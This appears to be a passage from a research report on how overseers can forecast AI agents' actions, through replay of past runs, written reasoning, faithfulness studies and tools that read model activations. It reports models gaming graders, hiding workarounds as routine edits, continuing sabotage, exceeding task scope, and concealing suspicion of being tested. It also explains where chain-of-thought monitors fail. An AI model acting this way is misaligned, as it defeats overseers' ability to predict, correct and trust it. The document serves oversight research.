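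Replay predicts how often a model will misbehave, but not which runs will go wrong. An overseer can use the predicted rate to decide how closely to watch the model. Replay can't detect behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, because the sample contains too few cases. At that rate, a service with 100 million messages a day would have 500 cases daily.

### When past runs mislead

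ProbGuard assumes that what happens next depends only on the current abstract state. Language-model agents often violate this assumption, because how they interpret a tool's output can depend on earlier steps, as it did for Claude Mythos 5 in its July incident. Two runs in the same abstract state can therefore have very different risks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. An expert could add facts about the agent's history to the state, but each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Ten facts give up to 1,024 states, and an agent would rarely or never visit many of them in 30 runs.

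Thirty runs is also a small sample. If an agent did no harm in any of them, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal guarantee for their household tasks would take between 530 and 100,000 runs, even if it allowed the predicted probability to be off by ten percentage points.

An overseer's interventions can distort the record. Suppose the administrator has halted the agent every time it entered the backup folder. Her log then contains no deletions of backups, so a program trained on it may predict that entering the folder is safe. If she relies on that forecast and stops halting the agent, it may delete the backups. She can avoid this by letting halted runs continue on a copy of the server and recording how they end.

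The method also requires someone to name the unsafe state in advance. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute didn't anticipate that an agent would invent identities to deceive a stranger, so they would have had no reason to list it as an unsafe state. Replay has a similar weakness because the graders look for listed categories of behaviour, although broad categories can catch some unexpected behaviour.

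A record of past runs can make plan summaries more useful. For each plan she approves, the administrator could note whether the agent followed it and the circumstances of any departures. Suppose the agent followed 95 of 100 plans on nights when compressing the logs freed enough space, but only 6 of 20 on nights when it freed too little. She could approve the plan and go home in the first case, but would know to ask for a new plan as soon as the logs were compressed in the second.

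## What an agent's written reasoning reveals about its next actions

Most current agents write out some reasoning just before each tool call. For an overseer who can read it, this text is more up to date than a plan the administrator approved an hour ago or a record of last month's runs. If it reads "Disk still at 92 per cent, so I'll remove the backups from before June", the overseer can predict the next step and may have a few seconds to stop it. But developers train models to write this text because it helps the models solve problems, and it may or may not help a reader predict the agent's next action.

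### Reasoning before an action and explanations after it

Reasoning that a language model writes before an action can influence the action, as any earlier text can, but an explanation it writes afterwards can't. If the administrator asks the agent why it deleted a folder, the model produces its reply from the log and her question, and it might have produced much the same reply about a folder that someone else had deleted.

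Reasoning written before an answer may have no influence on it. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model was told to name the official nicknamed the "masked man on the white horse" while reasoning about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a formal condition for reasoning to be worth reading. For a prompt *X*, reasoning *Z* and resulting action *O*, the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*) measures how much reading *Z* reduces uncertainty about *O* for someone who already knows *X*. If it is zero, the reasoning does not help that person predict the action.

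Suppose that on nights when the disk stays full, the server agent deletes old backups half the time and stops to ask the other half. The administrator has one bit of uncertainty about which it will do. If the agent's reasoning mentions the backups in the same way every night, reading it removes none of that uncertainty. If the agent says which action it will take and does so nine times out of ten, her uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning gives her 0.53 bits of information. That figure assumes an ideal reader, and a person in a hurry will learn less from the text.

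An agent may reason about a limit and still break it, so overseers can't conclude from such reasoning that it will comply. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning considered the scope of the task every time, but it still often attacked targets outside that scope. The wording of the task was a better guide to its behavior. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

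An agent can also write one thing and do another. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which models had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did so, its output was also much more likely to depart from its reasoning. An overseer would most need to rely on the reasoning in those runs.

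An overseer also has to be able to see the reasoning. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, had to compare GPT-6 Astra with an older model on some measures instead of with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the firm had no access to Sol's reasoning.

When an agent explains an action afterwards, the overseer already knows what it did, so the explanation needs to help her predict how it would act in other circumstances. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". If accurate, this is an excellent explanation of a foolish policy, because a reader could work out which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will accept. *Self-CTRL* proposes training models by scoring each explanation on how well an outside judge can use it to predict what the model does. By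 this standard, "I delete a backup only if a newer copy exists" is a much better explanation than "I deleted it to free some space".

### Do explanations help anyone predict a model?

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues used counterfactual simulation to test whether a language model's explanation helps readers predict its answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins as well. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader. The researchers found that explanations from models of the time often misled in this way, and that more plausible explanations were no more reliable.

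The group tested readers only when they could see the explanation. Newer studies also test readers without it, as Hase and Bansal did, to measure what the explanation adds. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models make yes-or-no judgements, mostly about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used general-knowledge questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and also tested human readers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts.

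| Study | Who predicted | Gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models | 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model explained |
| Hong and Roth | 28 people | 2 points (from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent) |
| Hong and Roth | A stronger and a weaker language model | About 15 points for the stronger, 31 for the weaker |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Five language models | None, before any training in explaining |

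Mayne and colleagues showed a predictor a model's verdict on one case and asked it to predict the model's verdict on another that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. They took all 7,000 pairs of cases from real data sets, because artificial changes can produce patients who make no medical sense.

A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so each gain was also divided by the largest gain possible. For example, a rise in accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent is a gain of 9 points out of a possible 30, or a normalized gain of 30 per cent. Normalized gains for the 18 models tested ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Using the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users led to the same conclusions.

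Other models also wrote explanations for the same answers. These helped predictors less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. A model therefore seems to have some information about itself that an outsider lacks, so the administrator has a reason to ask the agent why it deleted a folder, and not only ask a stronger model to guess.

But about 15 per cent of the explanations from the smallest model tested, and 6 to 9 per cent of those from the leading ones, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would drive on again.

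*Would this change your answer?* reports less favourable results on a subject closer to an overseer's problem. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors, whether the predictor was a small model or Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, many of them wrong.

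The type of task probably explains most of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues found gains for every model they tested, including six from the Qwen family. A verdict on a patient described by ten or so features depends on a few factors that a model can name, but an odd response to an open-ended request may have no such simple cause. Most of an agent's decisions are also open-ended, and overseers most need to foresee the odd ones.

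### People gained more confidence than accuracy

In Hong and Roth's study, 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first after seeing only its answer to the original question and then after also seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar pattern when people checked an agent's work with a better interface.

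The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped them predict the model's answer when it contained a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. They struggled when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't dealt with. One volunteer had read that something would be possible "if all conditions align", and could not tell what the model would answer once a condition was different. Others predicted correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

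The language models in the same study gained far more from explanations than the people did, perhaps partly because the models could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker model was right 40.5 per cent of the time without explanations. That is worse than chance, which suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, an explanation could raise the score just by making the model more willing to answer. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, when random guesses would match half the time. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with language models may therefore not carry over to human overseers.

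Step-by-step reasoning helped the language models no more than explanations written afterwards. The weaker model gained 30.2 points from the reasoning and 31.5 from the explanations, and the stronger model gained 14.9 and 15.6. This is less surprising given that both texts had to help with a new question. An administrator who wants to know the agent's very next action gains more from text written before that action.

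### Hints that models used but did not mention

Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it gives the real causes of what a model did. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen, tested whether models' written reasoning is faithful. The team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

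Someone who read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning would therefore have missed the real influence three times out of four. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones are harder to test this way. Mayne and colleagues argue that more capable models make fewer of the mistakes that such tests rely on, so researchers have few to count. They quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 report that it had no viable dedicated tests of faithfulness.

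A model's answers also vary between runs, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as proof. It adds that asking for an explanation can itself make a model's answers worse, so an overseer who asks for reasons may change the behaviour she is trying to understand.

OpenAI ran tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, excluding questions on which chance outweighed the effect of the hint. In a set of health questions that involved a patient's opinion, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning appeared independent of that information. A monitoring program that read only the reasoning had trouble detecting the influence, and it did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol even when their reasoning was equally long.

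Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions were more open than Sol's and mentioned the added information more often. An overseer could therefore learn something from Astra's answer that she would miss if she read only its reasoning, but not until Astra has answered.

### Faithful explanations and predictive ones

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by how well it helps predict the model's behavior. Hong and Roth treat faithfulness and predictive power as separate properties, and warn that an explanation can help people predict a model's behavior even if the model made it up afterwards. Separating the two is more useful for oversight, because an explanation can have either property without the other.

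Suppose the server agent says it compresses the logs first because they are the largest files, but it actually does so because most of its practice tasks in training began that way. The explanation is unfaithful, but the administrator can use it to predict the agent's first step correctly every night until someone uploads a folder of videos larger than the logs. The administrator then expects the agent to start with the videos, but it starts with the logs.

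The hint experiments are similar. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint and justified its answer with a chemical argument, a reader of the argument could usually have predicted the answer, since the argument led to it. The reader would have been wrong only about what the model would answer if the hint were missing or pointed to a different answer.

A faithful explanation can also be useless for prediction. The agent may correctly report that it moved a folder because nobody had opened it for a year, but the administrator can't infer from this what it will do when every remaining folder is in use. If the agent's choices are partly random, even a complete and accurate account of one run may not fit the next.

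If an overseer only wants to know an agent's next action in a familiar situation, an explanation that predicts it is enough, even if it doesn't give the agent's real reason. Faithfulness matters when something changes, because a made-up reason and the real one may then lead to different actions. The overseer can test how far to trust the agent's reasons by changing the conditions on a copy of the server, for example by adding the videos, and comparing what the agent does with what she would expect from its stated reasons.

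### Why hard tasks should bring reasoning into the open

The best argument for reading an agent's reasoning holds even if the agent is not candid. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation in sequence before it has to produce a token. Hard tasks take more steps than that, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division on paper. As long as the model writes in ordinary language, people can read its working too.

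If the argument holds, an agent can't carry out a complicated scheme without leaving a readable trace. Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity for monitoring fragile, since further training or a different kind of model could remove it. The argument also applies only to tasks that are too hard to do without writing. An agent may need pages of reasoning to work out how to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code, but it can delete a backup without writing any. Even in principle, then, an administrator can't count on the text to show a warning before an agent takes a simple destructive step.

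*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning sometimes failed to reveal what had influenced its behaviour, even when the model depended on that reasoning. So the failures can't all come from a model choosing an answer first and justifying it afterwards, and their cause is still unknown. The experiments used harmless behaviours and models with at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the leading models may behave differently when more is at stake.

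A model could get a perfect score on the same study's measure by listing every possible factor as influential. Similarly, an agent could mention the backups, the logs, the project folders and the payroll before every step. Its reasoning would never leave out the real reason, but an overseer couldn't use it to predict what the agent will do.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less of its reasoning down

OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model perform a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first did. In some tests, OpenAI adds something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether the addition affected the answer. In others, the monitor identifies the steps the model took, such as the theorem it used in a proof. A third group comes closest to an overseer's forecast, because the monitor predicts a property of the model's output, such as whether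 its code cheats to pass a test. Depending on the test run, the monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or both.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor detects by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for both Astra and Sol itself.

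When the monitor saw only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than Sol for most reasoning lengths. It also scored lower when the monitor saw everything. It scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and answers, but flaws in the tests caused part of that improvement.

Most of the decline in the first of these comparisons occurs because Astra writes much less than Sol at the same effort setting, and more often writes almost nothing, so the evidence a monitor needs is missing. The gap mostly closes when both write at length. An overseer who can choose the setting might therefore get more useful text by asking for more effort on risky jobs.

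Length is only part of the explanation. In programming tasks that had no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas Sol more openly described it as a way to bypass a constraint. A person who skimmed Astra's reasoning would have expected a routine edit. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, which Anthropic partly blamed for its own incidents, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

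Astra also relies less on written reasoning than its predecessors did. With reasoning switched off, it can do many more tasks than they could, including some where it must answer immediately with a number and so has no room to reason in the answer itself. Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the time horizon for work without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Anthropic reported a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves more problems without written reasoning.

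This weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it. A sufficiently hard task should still force a model to write out its reasoning, but tasks that were hard enough in 2025 may no longer be. An office agent's routine steps are likely to be among the first that a model can carry out without written reasoning.

Astra is also far better than Sol or GPT-5.5 at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models exam questions and told them, for example, to avoid certain words in their reasoning or write it only in lowercase. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. This doesn't show that Astra shapes its reasoning without being told to, but the ability makes its reasoning a less trustworthy record of how it reached an action.

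OpenAI doesn't yet know why the model's ability to shape its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause the increase. The ability to shape reasoning correlates with the ability to work without it.

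The drop in monitorability appeared even in tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything, though OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rightly stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitors. Astra does violate safety restrictions less often than Sol, as the overview also stresses, but this doesn't make up for the drop if the aim is to predict what an agent will do. An agent that rarely writes down why it acts gives its overseer few warnings of misbehaviour, even if it seldom misbehaves.

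OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Because overseers can't measure this themselves for each new model, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose how well written reasoning can be monitored. It arranges five conditions for successful monitoring in a chain, with an indicator for each. When several indicators deteriorate together, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

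With such disclosures, the administrator could judge whether she should trust the new version's reasoning as much as she trusted the old one's. If she shouldn't, she will need another way to learn what the agent is going to do. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally whether or not it writes anything down.

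## Reading plans from a model's internal activity

A monitor that reads activations can warn an overseer of a plan only if the activations represent that plan. As a language model processes text, it computes an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers, for each token at each of its many layers. The final layer's activations determine the next token. Some activations may also represent a deletion that the file-server agent will carry out ten steps later, but researchers have found plans in activations only in much simpler cases.

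### How to show that a model holds a plan

Researchers have good evidence that a model planned an action if they can decode the action from an activation well before the model takes it, and if changing what the activation represents changes the action to match.

Decoding an agent's future action from its activations doesn't by itself show that the agent has a plan. The simplest decoder is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to recorded examples. Suppose a probe applied to the server agent's activations at the start of each night predicts correctly, nine times out of ten, whether the agent will delete a backup. The agent may already have a plan to delete one. But if the disk is usually fullest on Fridays, and most deletions happen then, the probe may only be detecting the day of the week.

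A researcher can find out by changing the activation along the direction the probe reads, then letting the agent continue with the same disk and log. If the probe reads only the day, the agent will probably still delete the backups. The test needs a control, because any large change to an activation can disrupt a model. A random change of the same size should have less effect, and the edit should make the agent do the specific thing it represents, not just behave differently.

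The Friday probe, like an unfaithful explanation that happens to predict well, can still give an overseer a useful forecast until the firm's busiest day changes.

### A game agent's route

An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban meets both requirements. The player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error, without built-in planning software.

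Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two things for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Together, the readings showed the agent's route in advance. When the researchers added the vectors the probes had learned to the agent's activations to represent a different route, the agent usually followed that route. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

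Plans are unusually easy to find in an agent that plays Sokoban. The researchers knew what to look for, since any route consists of squares and directions. The agent can see the whole board, and chance never affects the result of a move. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the tree of possible futures has no chance nodes, so a complete plan can exist before the first move. There is no fixed list of the server agent's possible actions, and the agent finds out what is on the disk only as it works.

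### A rhyme one line ahead

Language models also plan, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible final words for that line, including "rabbit". The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

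When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". These results meet both parts of the test, but the plan was for a single word, seven words ahead. Someone who had decoded "rabbit" at the line break would have known how the line would end, but not the six words before it.

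The method also takes expertise. Lindsey and colleagues had to break the model's activity into features, which are recurring patterns that each correspond roughly to a concept, and trace how these features influenced one another. An overseer would need the results in a form she could read.

### Turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026 another group at Anthropic published a tool that describes activations in ordinary language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The tool consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study.

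One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. It never sees the text the original model was processing. The other copy, the activation reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original one, the paragraphs must have contained much of the information in it.

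Call the activation *h*, the verbalizer's text *z* and the rebuilt activation AR(*z*). Training minimizes the reconstruction error, which is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

*L* = E[‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²]

Here E stands for the average over many activations and many texts. The size of *L* means little by itself, so the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation, *h̄*. This gives the fraction of variance explained:

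FVE = 1 − *L* / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²]

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text is no more useful than guessing the mean.

The two models train together. The reconstructor learns by reducing the error between its output and the true activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into something close to the original activation.

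An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of a given passage. This usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the versions studied. The text still misses 20 to 40 per cent of the variation between activations, and a plan could be in the missing part.

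The loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing truthful or even readable descriptions, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To check the finished versions for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the initial summaries may have introduced a bias, since the verbalizer began by imitating another model's guesses.

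### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, so the word could be decoded before the model wrote it. To test whether this representation affected what the model wrote, they edited the text and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation.

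They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house", and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor converted both the original and the edited text into activations, and subtracting the first from the second gave a direction, Δ, that represents the edit. The researchers then added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break, after scaling it:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5, the change is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

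The edit succeeded only about half the time. Some lines came out oddly, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so removing the old plan seems to have been easier than installing a coherent new one. When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the reconstructor's edited version, Opus 4.6 didn't change its behaviour at all. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. The replacement may therefore have failed on Opus 4.6 because of a poor choice of layer, but the plan could also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction could be too rough.

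Another experiment tested whether an edit could change the model's answer without naming it, since the earlier edit might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but hid a formula among its instructions that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the verbalizer's text to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before the edit, and more often than after a random change. Because the edit named no particular answer, it must have worked by changing how the model represented the reward.

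Even this evidence is fragile. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### What the readings found in audits

Anthropic used the tool to investigate strange behaviour in models before release, and some of these cases are closer to an overseer's problem than a poem is. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. In five such conversations, the verbalizer's text mentioned the eventual language well before the model started writing in it, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language. The readings helped researchers find training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

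An overseer with these readings could have predicted the switch. But the researchers chose the conversations because the model had switched. To judge how well the readings predict a switch, we would also need to know how often the model represents a user as Russian and then answers in English.

The timing of a reading can also suggest that a model did not plan what it did. In one test, a rigged tool gave 492 as the answer to an arithmetic problem, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the mismatch at that point but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces causes inside the model, confirmed that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool. The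 lack of an earlier reference to deception is weaker evidence than a reference would be, because the verbalizer's text leaves out so much.

In a third case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. According to the verbalizer's text, the variable was a trick to mislead the grader. The model's written output didn't mention this, so someone reading its reasoning would have had no warning.

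In a more controlled test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score models' answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor then had to find the single motive behind dozens of such habits. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the tool succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for those without the tool, even with other interpretability tools.

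That is a large relative improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. The tool helped them connect habits to the motive but didn't significantly help them find more habits. A verbalizer trained on activity from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while one trained on activity from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but never the motive.

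### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

An employer tests an agent before deploying it to learn how it will behave in real use. If the agent behaves well because it recognizes the test, the result is a poor guide to that behavior. The agent may write in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but it can also represent the suspicion internally without writing it down.

To measure this in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbalizer describe the activations at each one, and used a language model to look for signs that the model was treating the task as a test. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions showed such a sign.

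| What Opus 4.6 was doing | Responses with signs of suspicion |
|---|---|
| Programming problems from a well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| A test of whether it would take destructive actions while programming | 16% |
| Real programming sessions inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | Less than 1% |

In the destructive-action test, the model never mentioned its suspicion. Both real programming sessions were about designing tests, so they were understandable false alarms. Suspicion exceeded 5 per cent in ten of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never expressed it in writing.

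Nobody can directly check what the model took the task to be, so the researchers tested whether their measurements changed as expected. Rewriting test prompts to sound like ordinary requests tended to lower the model's measured suspicion that it was being tested. Adding a representation of "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the measured suspicion, and subtracting it lowered the suspicion.

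The percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled, so they don't measure how confident the model is that it is being tested. If each description had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, sampling 50 descriptions per response would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses, and sampling 500 would wrongly flag about 39 per cent. Sampling can also miss real suspicion. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned its suspicion more often than the readings detected it, because those remarks took up only a small part of very long responses.

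Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test may not reveal what it thought at the time, because the question might prompt it to work out something it hadn't considered then, and a deceptive model could lie.

An agent's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an overseer only as far as it changes behaviour, as it apparently did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to zero, but rose to about 8 per cent when Anthropic's researchers subtracted the representation of being tested. Hsu and Arnesen, by contrast, found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference. They studied different models and tasks, so an employer would have to check for the effect in her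 own agent. The 8 per cent isn't a forecast for real use either, because subtracting the representation may have had other effects on the model.

### Invented details

The verbalizer's output often contains made-up details. For the carrot couplet, it included a quote about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, it included the name of a historical source that the passage didn't mention.

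False details are usually related to the real subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. If the administrator reads that the server agent is preparing to remove the backups from before June, she should have more confidence in "remove the backups" than in "before June", especially if several neighbouring descriptions mention the backups.

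False claims did not become much rarer during training, although the FVE rose. Evidently, a description can help rebuild an activation even if it gets details wrong. The researchers could count errors only in claims about the text the model had read, which they could check against that text. They had no such record of what the model was thinking.

Claims about plans are easier to check, because the administrator can compare them with the log, as she would her own forecasts. She should count false warnings as well as correct ones. Suppose the agent deletes a backup at one step in 200, and the readings produce a warning before 90 per cent of deletions and before 2 per cent of other steps. In 10,000 steps, she would get 45 correct warnings and 199 false ones, so only 18 per cent of the warnings would be right.

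An overseer who already has the log needs to know how much a reading adds to it. Anthropic's quantitative tests don't measure this. They show that the descriptions contain more useful information as training goes on, but the researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all the tests.

### Asking questions and listing words

Two other recent tools trade off detail, cost and reliability differently.

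| Tool | Input | Output | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few short paragraphs | Rebuild the activation, or edit the text and see whether behaviour changes |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer | Ask questions with known answers |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | A ranked list of words | Change the activation along a word's direction and see whether behaviour changes |

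Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles in December 2025. An overseer could ask an oracle a specific question directly, such as "Will the agent delete a backup?" But developers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know, and it may not generalize to others. The oracle can also guess its answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent, and one oracle confidently gave an invented, irrelevant reason for the model's answer to a request about electronic locks. An unprompted mention of backups in a verbalizer's text is therefore better evidence than a "yes" from an oracle.

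The Jacobian lens comes from Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method estimates how a small change in an activation, *h*, would change the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. The averages of these effects over many prompts and positions form a matrix, *J*, called the Jacobian. The lens then calculates

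softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

where *W* is the model's own table for converting the final layer into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains, the averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from influences that are specific to one context.

Older lenses mainly estimate the next token, but this one lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, possibly later in its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that researchers can use the lens to intervene in a model, which they could rarely do with the older ones. The new lens's main weakness for an overseer is that it works with single tokens. A list with "delete" and "backup" at the top would fit both an agent about to delete the backups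 and one reminding itself not to.

The amount of computation required may matter more than any of this in practice. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token log would produce five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer logs. If the administrator read only the last token before each tool call, a run of 540 calls would still produce 270,000 tokens, and she could no longer check which claims recur across neighbouring tokens. An engineering analysis, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, found that the Jacobian lens adds almost no computation to running a model if it looks for only a small set of words.

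### How far ahead an overseer could see

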